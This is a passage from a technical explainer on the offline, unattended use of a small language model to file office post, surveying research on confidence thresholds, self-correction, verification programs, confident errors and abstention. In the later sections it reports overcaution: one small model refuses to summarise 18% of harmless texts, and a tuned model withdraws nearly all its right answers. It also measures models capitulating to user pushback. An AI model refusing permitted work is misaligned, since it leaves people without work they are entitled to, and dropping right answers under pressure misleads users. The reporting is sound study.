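5. Run the second batch and count the errors among the letters the laptop would file. To certify a 10% risk, it can make no errors in 29 filings, one in 46, two in 61 or four in 100.
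6. If the model fails, leave all the letters for the owner or try again with a better signal and a fresh second batch. Trying new thresholds on the same batch until one passes would invalidate the guarantee.
7. Look at each important folder separately. If there are too few examples to certify it, hold back every letter the model would put there.
8. During the absence, also hold back letters in a new language or of a kind that wasn't in the test, whatever their confidence. The certificate covers only post like the marked letters, and Shen's guarantee likewise lapses if the mix of inputs changes, which the laptop would have to detect without an answer key.

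## What can the system do offline with an answer it distrusts?

When an answer falls below the threshold, the laptop can leave the letter for the owner, try again, check the answer against something other than the model, or wait for a connection and ask a larger model. Leaving the letter is the safe default. Ordinary programs can confirm or correct some answers by redoing a sum or searching the text, neither of which depends on the model. Asking a small model to reconsider without new evidence is risky because it often replaces right answers with wrong ones.

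### Leaving it for a person

For filing, giving no answer and deferring to the owner both put the letter in a review folder. The difference matters when another step depends on the answer. If a second program adds up the month's bills, it has to wait for the held letter or mark its total as incomplete. Otherwise the total will leave out a bill without anyone noticing.

At forty documents a day, holding back 30% leaves the owner 60 letters to review after a five-day week. The laptop can shorten the review by saving the two most likely folders for each letter and the reason it didn't file it. Some letters can't wait for the owner's return. Leaving a bill due on Thursday in the queue until Monday does far more harm than taking up a minute of the owner's time. A program can search the text of every held letter for dates before the owner's return and show the letters that contain one to the colleague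 who does the scanning.

### Asking the model to reconsider

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On school maths, GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

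Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The models couldn't reliably assess whether their reasoning was right, and the request for a review added text that could push them towards a different answer. Many wrong options in CommonSenseQA look relevant to the question, so the models always had a plausible alternative to switch to. Filing documents on the laptop presents the same problem, since a bank's letter about an insurance policy could go in either of two folders.

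Whether a second attempt helps depends on how often the first was right. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $h$ the share of right answers that revision spoils and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

This is positive only if $a < r/(r+h)$. A model that is equally likely to correct a wrong answer and to spoil a right one therefore improves only if more than half of its original answers were wrong.

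In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) measured both rates on trivia questions when a user objected to the answer, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Pushback helps if accuracy is below | Change for a model that starts at 70% |
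|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% | −21 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20% | −19 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 29% | −26 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 36% | −13 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% | −7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% | −12 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% | −4 points |

Aamir and Bin Adil call the operation roughly neutral at 7 to 8 billion parameters because the two rates are about equal, but that is true only for a model that starts near 50% accuracy. The repair rates are also uncertain. The researchers kept only questions that a simple text match had marked correct, so the "wrong" answers were borderline cases that a stricter judge then rejected. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to repair. On the other hand, an objection puts more pressure on a model than a neutral request to check.

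Zhang asked 29 open models, most of them larger than the laptop's, to review their answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on school maths and in 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The passage questions are closest to the laptop's work. Zhang also compared five instructions on these questions across 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and pressing the model to switch turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

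Llama-3.1-8B made the biggest gain on school maths, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 17.4% is a very low starting score, given that the much older Llama 2 had scored 62% on the same test. Zhang marks an answer wrong if the program can't read it, so part of the gain may come from a second chance to finish an answer or put it in the right format.

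Under the formula, revising only doubtful answers should work better than revising all of them, because a smaller share of the doubtful ones are right. Of the ten invented filings, three had a confidence below 0.65, and one of those was right. Pushing back on such letters would raise accuracy from 33% to about 40% with Qwen2.5-7B's rates, but lower it to about 28% with Qwen2.5-1.5B's. Even 40% is far below the 90% required for the laptop to file a letter, so the revised answers would still belong in the review folder.

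Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions separate from its training set. Training a classifier also requires marked answers, which the owner could use to improve the confidence signal instead.

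### Is checking easier than answering?

Self-correction rests on the idea that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this by drawing 128 answers to each question, having the same model score them and keeping those with high scores. They define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

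On maths problems, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models, including a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, with nearly every scoring method. The gap grew with training compute when measured relative to the room left for improvement. All of these models were base models.

The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it stayed below one percentage point for models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, presumably because a model that never learned a fact can't check it either. Checking a finished 4-by-4 Sudoku grid is easy enough for a short program to do without mistakes, yet Qwen2-7B gained nothing from checking its own grids, while the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 9% to 26%.

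In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it themselves, and they kept the ability to judge longer when training moved on to other subjects. This doesn't have to contradict the tiny gap that Song and colleagues found, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas a model that checks its own work has to reject a mistake it already found plausible.

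The models failed differently when facts changed. After further training on a new answer, they produced it but still approved the old one. If a postal rate changed during the training period, the laptop's model might therefore confirm both the old and new rates.

Two other results suggest limits to what a better prompt can achieve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), larger models corrected fewer of their errors when asked to locate them first; GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct a mistake more readily when the prompt presents it as someone else's. The laptop's prompt could present the model's own filing as a colleague's draft, but the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers this would spoil.

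The model's P(True) can still help decide which letters the owner should see, but it doesn't show which folder would be better.

### Checks by ordinary programs

A program that adds up an invoice gives the same result however confident the model was. The table lists the main checks that need neither a person nor a network.

| Check | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
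| Format rules | The answer and a list of allowed folders and fields | Missing fields, invented folders, impossible dates | A wrong value in the right format |
| Calculator | The amounts the model copied from an invoice | A total that doesn't match its lines | Two errors that cancel out |
| Program tests | Code the model wrote, with sample inputs and known results | Code that crashes or gives a wrong result | Cases the tests don't cover |
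| Database look-up | A supplier's name and account number | A number that differs from the record | New suppliers and outdated records |
| Text search | Names, dates and amounts from the summary | Values that aren't in the letter | A real value in the wrong role, such as last month's balance |
| Fact-checking model | Each claim in the summary and the letter's text | Unsupported claims, even when reworded | Important facts the summary left out |

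A program can combine several of these checks. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one that looks for each extracted value in the source, allows near matches, checks sums across fields and turns the results into a single score. Allowing near matches helps when the scanner reads "O" for "0", but it is dangerous for amounts, because €421 is also a near match for €412.

The best measurements of how much such checks help small models come from maths. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) first asked models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to verify additions of several three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the sums grew longer, but letting it write and run code prevented most of this decline.

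They then built a two-stage checker. The small model writes 64 solutions to a problem and turns each into a short program. If the program's result contradicts the solution, the system discards that solution. A scoring model of the same size rates the rest. The system then adds up the ratings of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Llama-3.2-1B with this method beat Llama-3.1-8B answering once. Both stages use models fine-tuned on examples from larger models, and the owner would have to do that fine-tuning before going offline.

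The program check helped most in algebra, number theory and counting. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems, and the filter can't recover a correct solution that it wrongly discards. It is also slow if the scoring model writes an explanation for each rating. One solution, with its program and written rating, took about 5,600 tokens, or nearly four minutes at 25 tokens a second. A version that gives only a score needs about 1,200 tokens.

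An invoice is easier to check, because the owner can write the code for the addition once and the model never has to turn its reasoning into code. But the model still has to copy the amounts into the program, and if it skips a line, the sum will be wrong even though the invoice is correct. So when a check fails, the mistake could be in the invoice or in the model's copying.

A program can also check the model's answer and return any errors for another attempt. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), the share of gpt-5.4-mini's claims that were correct rose from 64% to 88% when a program checked its text against structured data in this way. A model can raise that share by leaving facts out, so the program also listed what was missing. On the laptop, the equivalent is to require an amount, a date and a sender in every summary of a bill.

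### Trying again after a failed check

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that the obvious way to retry makes very small models more likely to repeat the mistake. In this method, the system leaves the failed attempt in the prompt, adds the error message and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on code repair and on tool calls, which are written instructions for another program to run. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

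To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the effect remained, and 83% of it came from the presence of the failed text. The models reacted to some error messages, but their tendency to copy was stronger. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because the instruction has to mention the call.

Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was even worse. With greedy decoding, the same prompt gives the same answer, so the model repeated its mistake. Replacing the failed text with a description of the problem eliminated 76% of the effect. If the laptop's model returns a date of 31 June, the next prompt should state that June has only 30 days and leave out the earlier answer.

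Larger models don't reliably use good feedback either. In *CCTU* (2026), a rule checker gave models detailed feedback on which constraints they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of the violations, and every other model fixed less than 60%. The laptop can reasonably retry once. If the second answer also fails, the letter should go to the owner, because repeated attempts will eventually produce a wrong answer that happens to pass.

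### Comparing a summary with the letter

Small models trained only to compare claims with a source can check whether "the contract ends in May" follows from "we will terminate the agreement on 3 May", which a text search can't do. *MiniCheck* (2024) presented one with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model of about 8 billion parameters splits a response into claims, and a 435-million-parameter checker compares each claim with passages from the source. The checker needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

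A general-purpose small model makes a poor checker. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B accepted 91 to 97% of the claims in two document-checking benchmarks. A checker that accepts so many claims will miss most of the unsupported ones.

These systems are usually measured by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. A system that accepts every claim scores 50%. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-marked datasets, Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6%. *GauntletScore* (2026) reached 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best published checkers, but its results ranged from 60% to 91% depending on the dataset. It lists no model size, so its score may not be achievable on the laptop.

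A checker with a balanced accuracy of about 80% still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose forty summaries contain 120 claims, six of them unsupported, and the checker classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 5 of the 6 unsupported claims and 23 of the 114 supported ones. The owner would have to review 28 claims to find five errors, which may be worthwhile for contracts but not for newsletters.

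Before checking an answer about a letter, the program should compare the letter's length with the checker's limit. If the software silently drops the third page, it will reject true claims about that page. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested detectors that run on an ordinary processor and found them near chance on one of three tasks, largely because the software cut off long inputs. Checking the text in chunks recovered much of the lost performance but took considerably more processor time.

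### A second small model as judge

The laptop could also run a second model on each letter and hold back any letter the two models file differently. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each misfiles 20% of the letters, with nine wrong folders to choose from. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across those folders, both would pick the same wrong folder for only 0.4% of the letters. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, they would agree on a wrong folder for 10% of the letters, and comparing them would miss half of the first model's errors.

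Real models' errors are far from independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 ten-option questions. On 160 of them, every model was wrong. If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one, but on one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually more accurate. A Qwen paired with a Gemma should therefore be a better check than two sizes of Qwen.

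Sending a doubtful answer to a different kind of model doesn't necessarily fix it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing doubtful cases from one kind of model to the other brought only small gains.

Letting the two models argue adds a further risk, that a model may abandon a right answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), counterarguments overturned 97.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers, compared with 17.5% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Huang and colleagues found that three copies of a model debating over two rounds scored 83.0% on school maths, while a simple vote among the same number of answers scored 88.2%. Two models on the laptop should therefore answer without access to each other's output.

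### Waiting for a connection

If the laptop goes online each evening, it can send the day's doubtful letters to a larger model, provided the owner allows them to leave the machine. In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to choose which questions to send. They tested eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with eight confidence methods on 14 datasets, using Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini as the larger model. The tests covered more than 1,500 settings, and the later version of the paper covers over 5,000.

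The methods that worked best were perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as average log-probability, and probes trained on hidden states, including probes trained only on other datasets. Stated confidence was consistently poor. A 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the fifth of everyday-physics questions where the small model was most confident, so sending those questions to GPT-4o mini would have gained almost nothing. As in Nguyen's tests, though, much of the benefit of escalation comes from the larger model itself.

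Chuang and colleagues also found that the distribution of confidence values depended mainly on the model and the method, and was nearly the same on every dataset. A threshold chosen on 13 datasets therefore sent about the intended share of questions from the fourteenth. This is compatible with Shen's result that thresholds fail on new tasks, because the share of answers let through can stay the same while more of them are wrong. So the owner can predict how many letters will be in the queue, but not how many errors will be among the filed ones.

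Some toolkits combine local and remote models. Firebase's *Build hybrid experiences in Web apps with on-device and cloud-hosted models* is a guide to one for websites. Such a toolkit may call the cloud only when the local model is missing or the device can't run it, so it won't necessarily escalate doubtful answers. Unless the documentation names a confidence score as the trigger, developers should plan to write that rule themselves. Cactus Hybrid makes this easier by returning a confidence score with each answer.

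### The three misfiled letters

A threshold of 0.9 would hold back two of the three errors among the ten invented filings: the tax query and the contract amendment. The payment reminder would still go to Advertising, because its confidence was exactly 0.90.

A look-up could correct the tax query if the owner has listed the tax office as a sender whose letters always go to Tax. A text search could stop the reminder from being filed under Advertising, because a letter that contains a known supplier's name and the words "amount due" shouldn't go there. Both checks take a fraction of a second, so the laptop should run them on every letter, not only those below the threshold. No such rule covers the contract amendment. A second model might suggest Contracts, but it might also repeat the mistake, so the letter should wait for the owner or the evening's connection.

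These rules change which letters the laptop files, so the owner has to apply them when testing the threshold on marked letters. If the laptop also files letters that first fell below the threshold but then passed a check or a retry, the test has to count errors in those letters too. Otherwise the certificate covers only the letters that were above the threshold from the start and leaves out the most doubtful letters the laptop files.

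## Which errors do self-checks miss?

Self-checks miss errors when every signal looks as it would for a right answer. The misfiled payment reminder had a confidence of 0.90, the same as the correctly filed dentist's letter, so no threshold could hold back the reminder and let the letter through. In one large test, instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 2.5 to 9.3% of factual questions wrongly while assigning very high probability to those answers. When two of the models answered again, they repeated most of their high-probability errors.

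### Why some errors are undetectable from inside

Suppose the price of a stamp goes up at midnight. With greedy decoding, the laptop's model gives the same price at 23:59 and at 00:01, with the same token probabilities and hidden states, because its parameters haven't changed. The first answer is right and the second is wrong. For any signal $s$ computed from the model alone and any threshold $\tau$,

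$$\Pr(s<\tau \mid \text{right}) = \Pr(s<\tau \mid \text{wrong})$$

so the AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. Sampling ten answers doesn't help, because both sets of ten come from the same distribution.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result. Their example is a question about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. To do the right thing in both cases with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the model would need

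$$P(\text{right answer}) \geq 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{decline}) \geq 1-\varepsilon$$

for the same question. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

The proof assumes the model stays the same when the facts change. But a real study would probably have left traces in the training text, so the model would often process the question differently than if the study were invented. The limit applies fully only when nothing the model has processed depends on the true answer, as with the new stamp price.

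The argument doesn't rule out signals other than the text. In Mason and Anand's tests on four model families, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, so it tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757. Facts from outside the model can help even when its hidden states can't. For example, a recent letter on the laptop may mention the new price.

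*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in most cases, no detector can learn to recognise hallucinations from correct statements alone. Detection becomes possible in principle if the detector also learns from errors labelled by experts.

### How often models are confidently wrong

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of five models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error when its typical token probability was at least 95%. The last column is calculated from their counts.

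| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share wrong among the tuned model's answers at 95% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 23% |

If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers in the last column would be wrong. But confident errors made up only about 5 to 16% of all the tuned models' errors, so a high threshold would still have stopped most mistakes.

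The exact frequencies of confident errors are uncertain, because Qwen3-8B has 1,768 in the main results but 924 in another comparison on the same questions. Both figures are far above the base model's. Human annotators confirmed 493 of a sample of 500 errors. One example is the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which is by John le Carré.

Confident errors increased at every stage of tuning in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the intermediate models. The rate was 0.3% in the base model, 1.2% after training on example answers, 2.8% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.8% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also increased, from 6% to 25% of questions, so tuning raised the probabilities the model gave to both right and wrong answers.

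Asking the model again often failed to expose its confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated 68% of them and Qwen3-8B repeated 72%, similar to how Gemma3-1B repeated its answers in Mudgal's tests. The right answer appeared in only 6 to 7% of the new attempts. Among answers with a probability of at least 95%, agreement between ten samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

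Other signals did better on the same kind of answer. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities reached 0.69 and 0.73, and a linear probe on a late layer of Mistral-7B, trained on several thousand labelled answers, reached about 0.8. But when Huang and colleagues used entropy to discard a fifth of the high-probability answers, accuracy among the rest rose only from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen. Comparing answers with a second model's can also catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that models disagree more on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, although different models share many errors.

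A model can be confidently wrong about a question it usually answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave similar results.

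Simhi and colleagues also compared two introductory texts. In the tuned models, 18 to 36% of the confident errors found with either text occurred with both, compared with 7 to 11% expected by chance. These errors are therefore not purely random, but most appeared with only one of the texts, so rewording the prompt could expose some errors that repeating it would miss.

A person reading the output can't easily spot confident errors either. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers app developers. They trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging. Its AUROC was 0.55. Agreement between five sampled answers did much better on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.75. This doesn't contradict the results for Mistral and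 Qwen, because Apple's model gives almost every answer a confidence near 99%, so its "confident" answers include many guesses that change from run to run.

### Where confident errors come from

To predict training text well when it often repeats a false claim, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a model must give that claim a high probability. Confident errors also occur on obscure subjects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, they were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. When Mistral-7B made confident errors on PopQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd, so the program couldn't recover the answer by checking the model's second choice. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that high-confidence false answers often persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

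**Outdated facts.** An old stamp price was right when the training text was written, and the model may have learned it very well. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that were more accurate in general tended to decline less often on questions whose answers had changed since training, so more knowledge can make this problem worse.

**False premises.** A question such as "When does the discount in this letter expire?" assumes there is a discount. Pandey and colleagues asked 110 questions with false premises, and Apple's model confidently answered 69% of them. The rate was 26% for Gemma 3 4B, 13% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7% for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral, so size isn't the main cause. These wrong answers varied between samples, unlike those in Huang and colleagues' tests. On a separate set of 76 questions, Apple's model confidently answered 75%, but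 only 3% when answers were withheld if five samples disagreed.

**Errors in the supplied documents.** If a supplier prints €421 on a bill that should be for €412, the model will copy €421 correctly and with high confidence, and a text search will confirm that the figure matches the bill. The laptop can catch the mistake only by comparing the bill with something else, such as the contract or last month's bill. Similarly, if a contract defines "delivery date" on a page that the colleague forgot to scan, the model will use the ordinary meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested a model called Jev on questions that depended on such definitions. Jev's confidence detected errors well when the definition was supplied, but had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66 when it was missing.

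### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. Some contain false premises or have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A response counts as an abstention if it declines, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing.

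Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size had almost no effect on how well they abstained. On average, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters abstained about as well as the versions with 70 and 405 billion. Two models trained to reason, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse at this even in maths and science, which reasoning training usually targets. Letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its rate of abstention stayed the same or fell.

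The written reasoning often expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A program could search the reasoning for signs of doubt, but false alarms also increased when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more false alarms.

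Later work on smaller models confirms the pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Even when the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, the models abstained less reliably than people and than their own non-reasoning versions. They usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on.

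Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a reward that penalised reasoning after that point. The share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer rose by about 17 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3. A simpler first step for the laptop's owner is to run Qwen3.5-4B with and without reasoning on a few letters that lack an amount or a date.

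### Right answers held back

In Huang and colleagues' results, a threshold of 95% would have held back between 30% and 55% of the tuned models' right answers. A cautious prompt can discard just as many. When they told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it dropped 75% of its confident errors but also 35% of its confident right answers. Asking a version of Tülu 3 to review its answers removed over 99% of the confident errors, but only because it withdrew nearly every answer, including 98% of the right ones.

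Some models refuse tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Apple's model declined to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, or 18%, while the three other small models in the audit declined none. Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. At that rate, the office would lack about seven of its forty summaries each day.

Training can also push a model into declining everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why. Let $p_S$ be the probability of a right answer, $p_F$ of declining and $p_E$ of an error. An obvious method gives 1 point for a right answer and $c$ points for declining, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and so maximises $p_S + c\,p_F$. Once the model declines almost every time, it hardly ever produces a right answer to learn from, and the training updates shrink towards zero. They instead maximise

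$$(1-c)\ln p_S + c\,\ln(1-p_E)$$

The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so there is always pressure to keep solving problems.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters this way. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9% and reduced correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Even so, these figures imply that at least a third of the remaining answers were wrong.

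### Tests that flatter self-checks

Multiple-choice tests make the task easier by always listing the right answer. In real work, a letter may belong in none of the laptop's folders. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes use such tests as an easier substitute for free text. The format can raise or lower AUROC. Phalod's multiple-choice results for P(True) were mostly higher than those that Kapikiran and colleagues got with free text, but Nguyen's log-probabilities worked better on free text.

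An automatic grader can hide the errors that self-checks miss if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a language model grades the ten invented filings and, like the laptop's model, mistakes the payment reminder for advertising. It then marks that filing as right, which raises the varied signal's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.97 even though the signal hasn't improved and the owner still pays late.

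Grading errors don't always make a confidence signal look better than it is. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared automatic and human grading for four models and seven confidence signals. Grading errors distorted the results most for the more informative signals, and a grader's accuracy only roughly predicted how much its errors would distort the results. Santilli and colleagues favour language models as graders but advise checking them against human judgements first. AbstentionBench's grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which is good enough to compare large groups of models but too noisy to trust small differences.

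An error rate is also hard to interpret without the number of answers withheld. With five-sample agreement, Apple's model reduced its confident errors from 57% to 5% of a set of trivia questions, but it answered only 28% of the questions, and 17% of those answers were wrong. The 5% is so low because it counts every withheld answer as a success. Tests with only unanswerable questions have the same weakness, since a model that always declines gets a perfect score.

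### When an imperfect check is worth using

The best defence of self-checks is that they don't have to catch every error to save time. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $w$ the share of wrong answers that a check holds back and $r$ the share of right answers that it holds back. Compared with filing everything, the average saving per letter is

$$e\,w\,(C_{\text{error}} - C_{\text{hold}}) - (1-e)\,r\,C_{\text{hold}}$$

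Suppose the laptop processes 200 letters and would file 90% of them correctly. As before, an error takes up ten minutes and a held letter takes up one. The check holds back half of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, close to the rates that Aravindan and Kejriwal measured for Second Guess.

| | Errors filed | Letters held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File everything | 20 | 0 | 200 minutes |
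| Use the check | 10 | 37 | 137 minutes |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 200 | 200 minutes |

The check saves 63 minutes even though it misses half of the errors. If each error wasted only two minutes, the check would raise the total from 40 minutes to 57.

When a model is weak, holding back every answer can take less time than using a self-check. Apple's model got 59 of 103 trivia questions wrong. With five-sample agreement, it released 5 wrong answers and held back 74 questions. At 10 minutes per wrong answer released and 1 minute per question held back, as before, answering everything would take 590 minutes, using the check would take 124, and holding everything back would take 103. The check is much better than trusting every answer, but the model isn't accurate enough for the job.

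These sums are based on the assumption that the errors a check misses take up no more of the owner's time than the ones it catches. A bill filed under Advertising could take up 50 minutes instead of ten. If all ten missed errors were of that kind, they would take up 500 minutes, and the owner would do better to sort all 200 letters by hand.

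## Does quality hold when a system runs for weeks unattended?

Quality can hold for weeks if the system treats each job separately and doesn't build on its own earlier output. With fixed parameters, greedy decoding and the same prompt, a model will file a given letter in the same folder in week three as on day one. Quality falls when each step depends on the last, when the system stores its own mistakes and reads them back, or when the incoming work changes. Most of the evidence on long runs comes from models larger than the laptop's, and the tests that include small models cover at most a few hundred exchanges.

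### What can change

A model's context is the text it reads before it answers. If the program clears the context after every letter, the model handles the fortieth letter of the day the same way as the first. If the program keeps one conversation open all week, the model reads each new letter after a growing number of earlier letters and answers. Some systems also have a memory, a file of notes that remains after a conversation ends.

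The incoming letters change too. Suppose the model files 95% of familiar letters correctly but only 60% of letters from new senders or about new subjects. If these unfamiliar letters grow from 2% of the post in the first week to 20% in the tenth, accuracy drops from about 94% to 88%, even though nothing on the laptop has changed.

### Separate jobs and chains

At 99% accuracy, the laptop would misfile about two of the 200 letters that arrive in a five-day week. The rate would be the same in week ten, because a mistake with one letter has no effect on the next.

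Suppose the model also keeps a running total of what the office owes, adding each new bill to the previous total. One wrong addition makes every later total wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and nothing repairs an error, the chance of $n$ correct steps in a row is $p^n$. For 100 steps with a 99% chance of success each, that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$:

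$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, a model that is 90% reliable per step lasts about 7 steps, one that is 99% reliable lasts 69, and one that is 99.9% reliable lasts 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point per step, but it makes the chain ten times longer.

The formula assumes that the model is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task much like the running total. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning.

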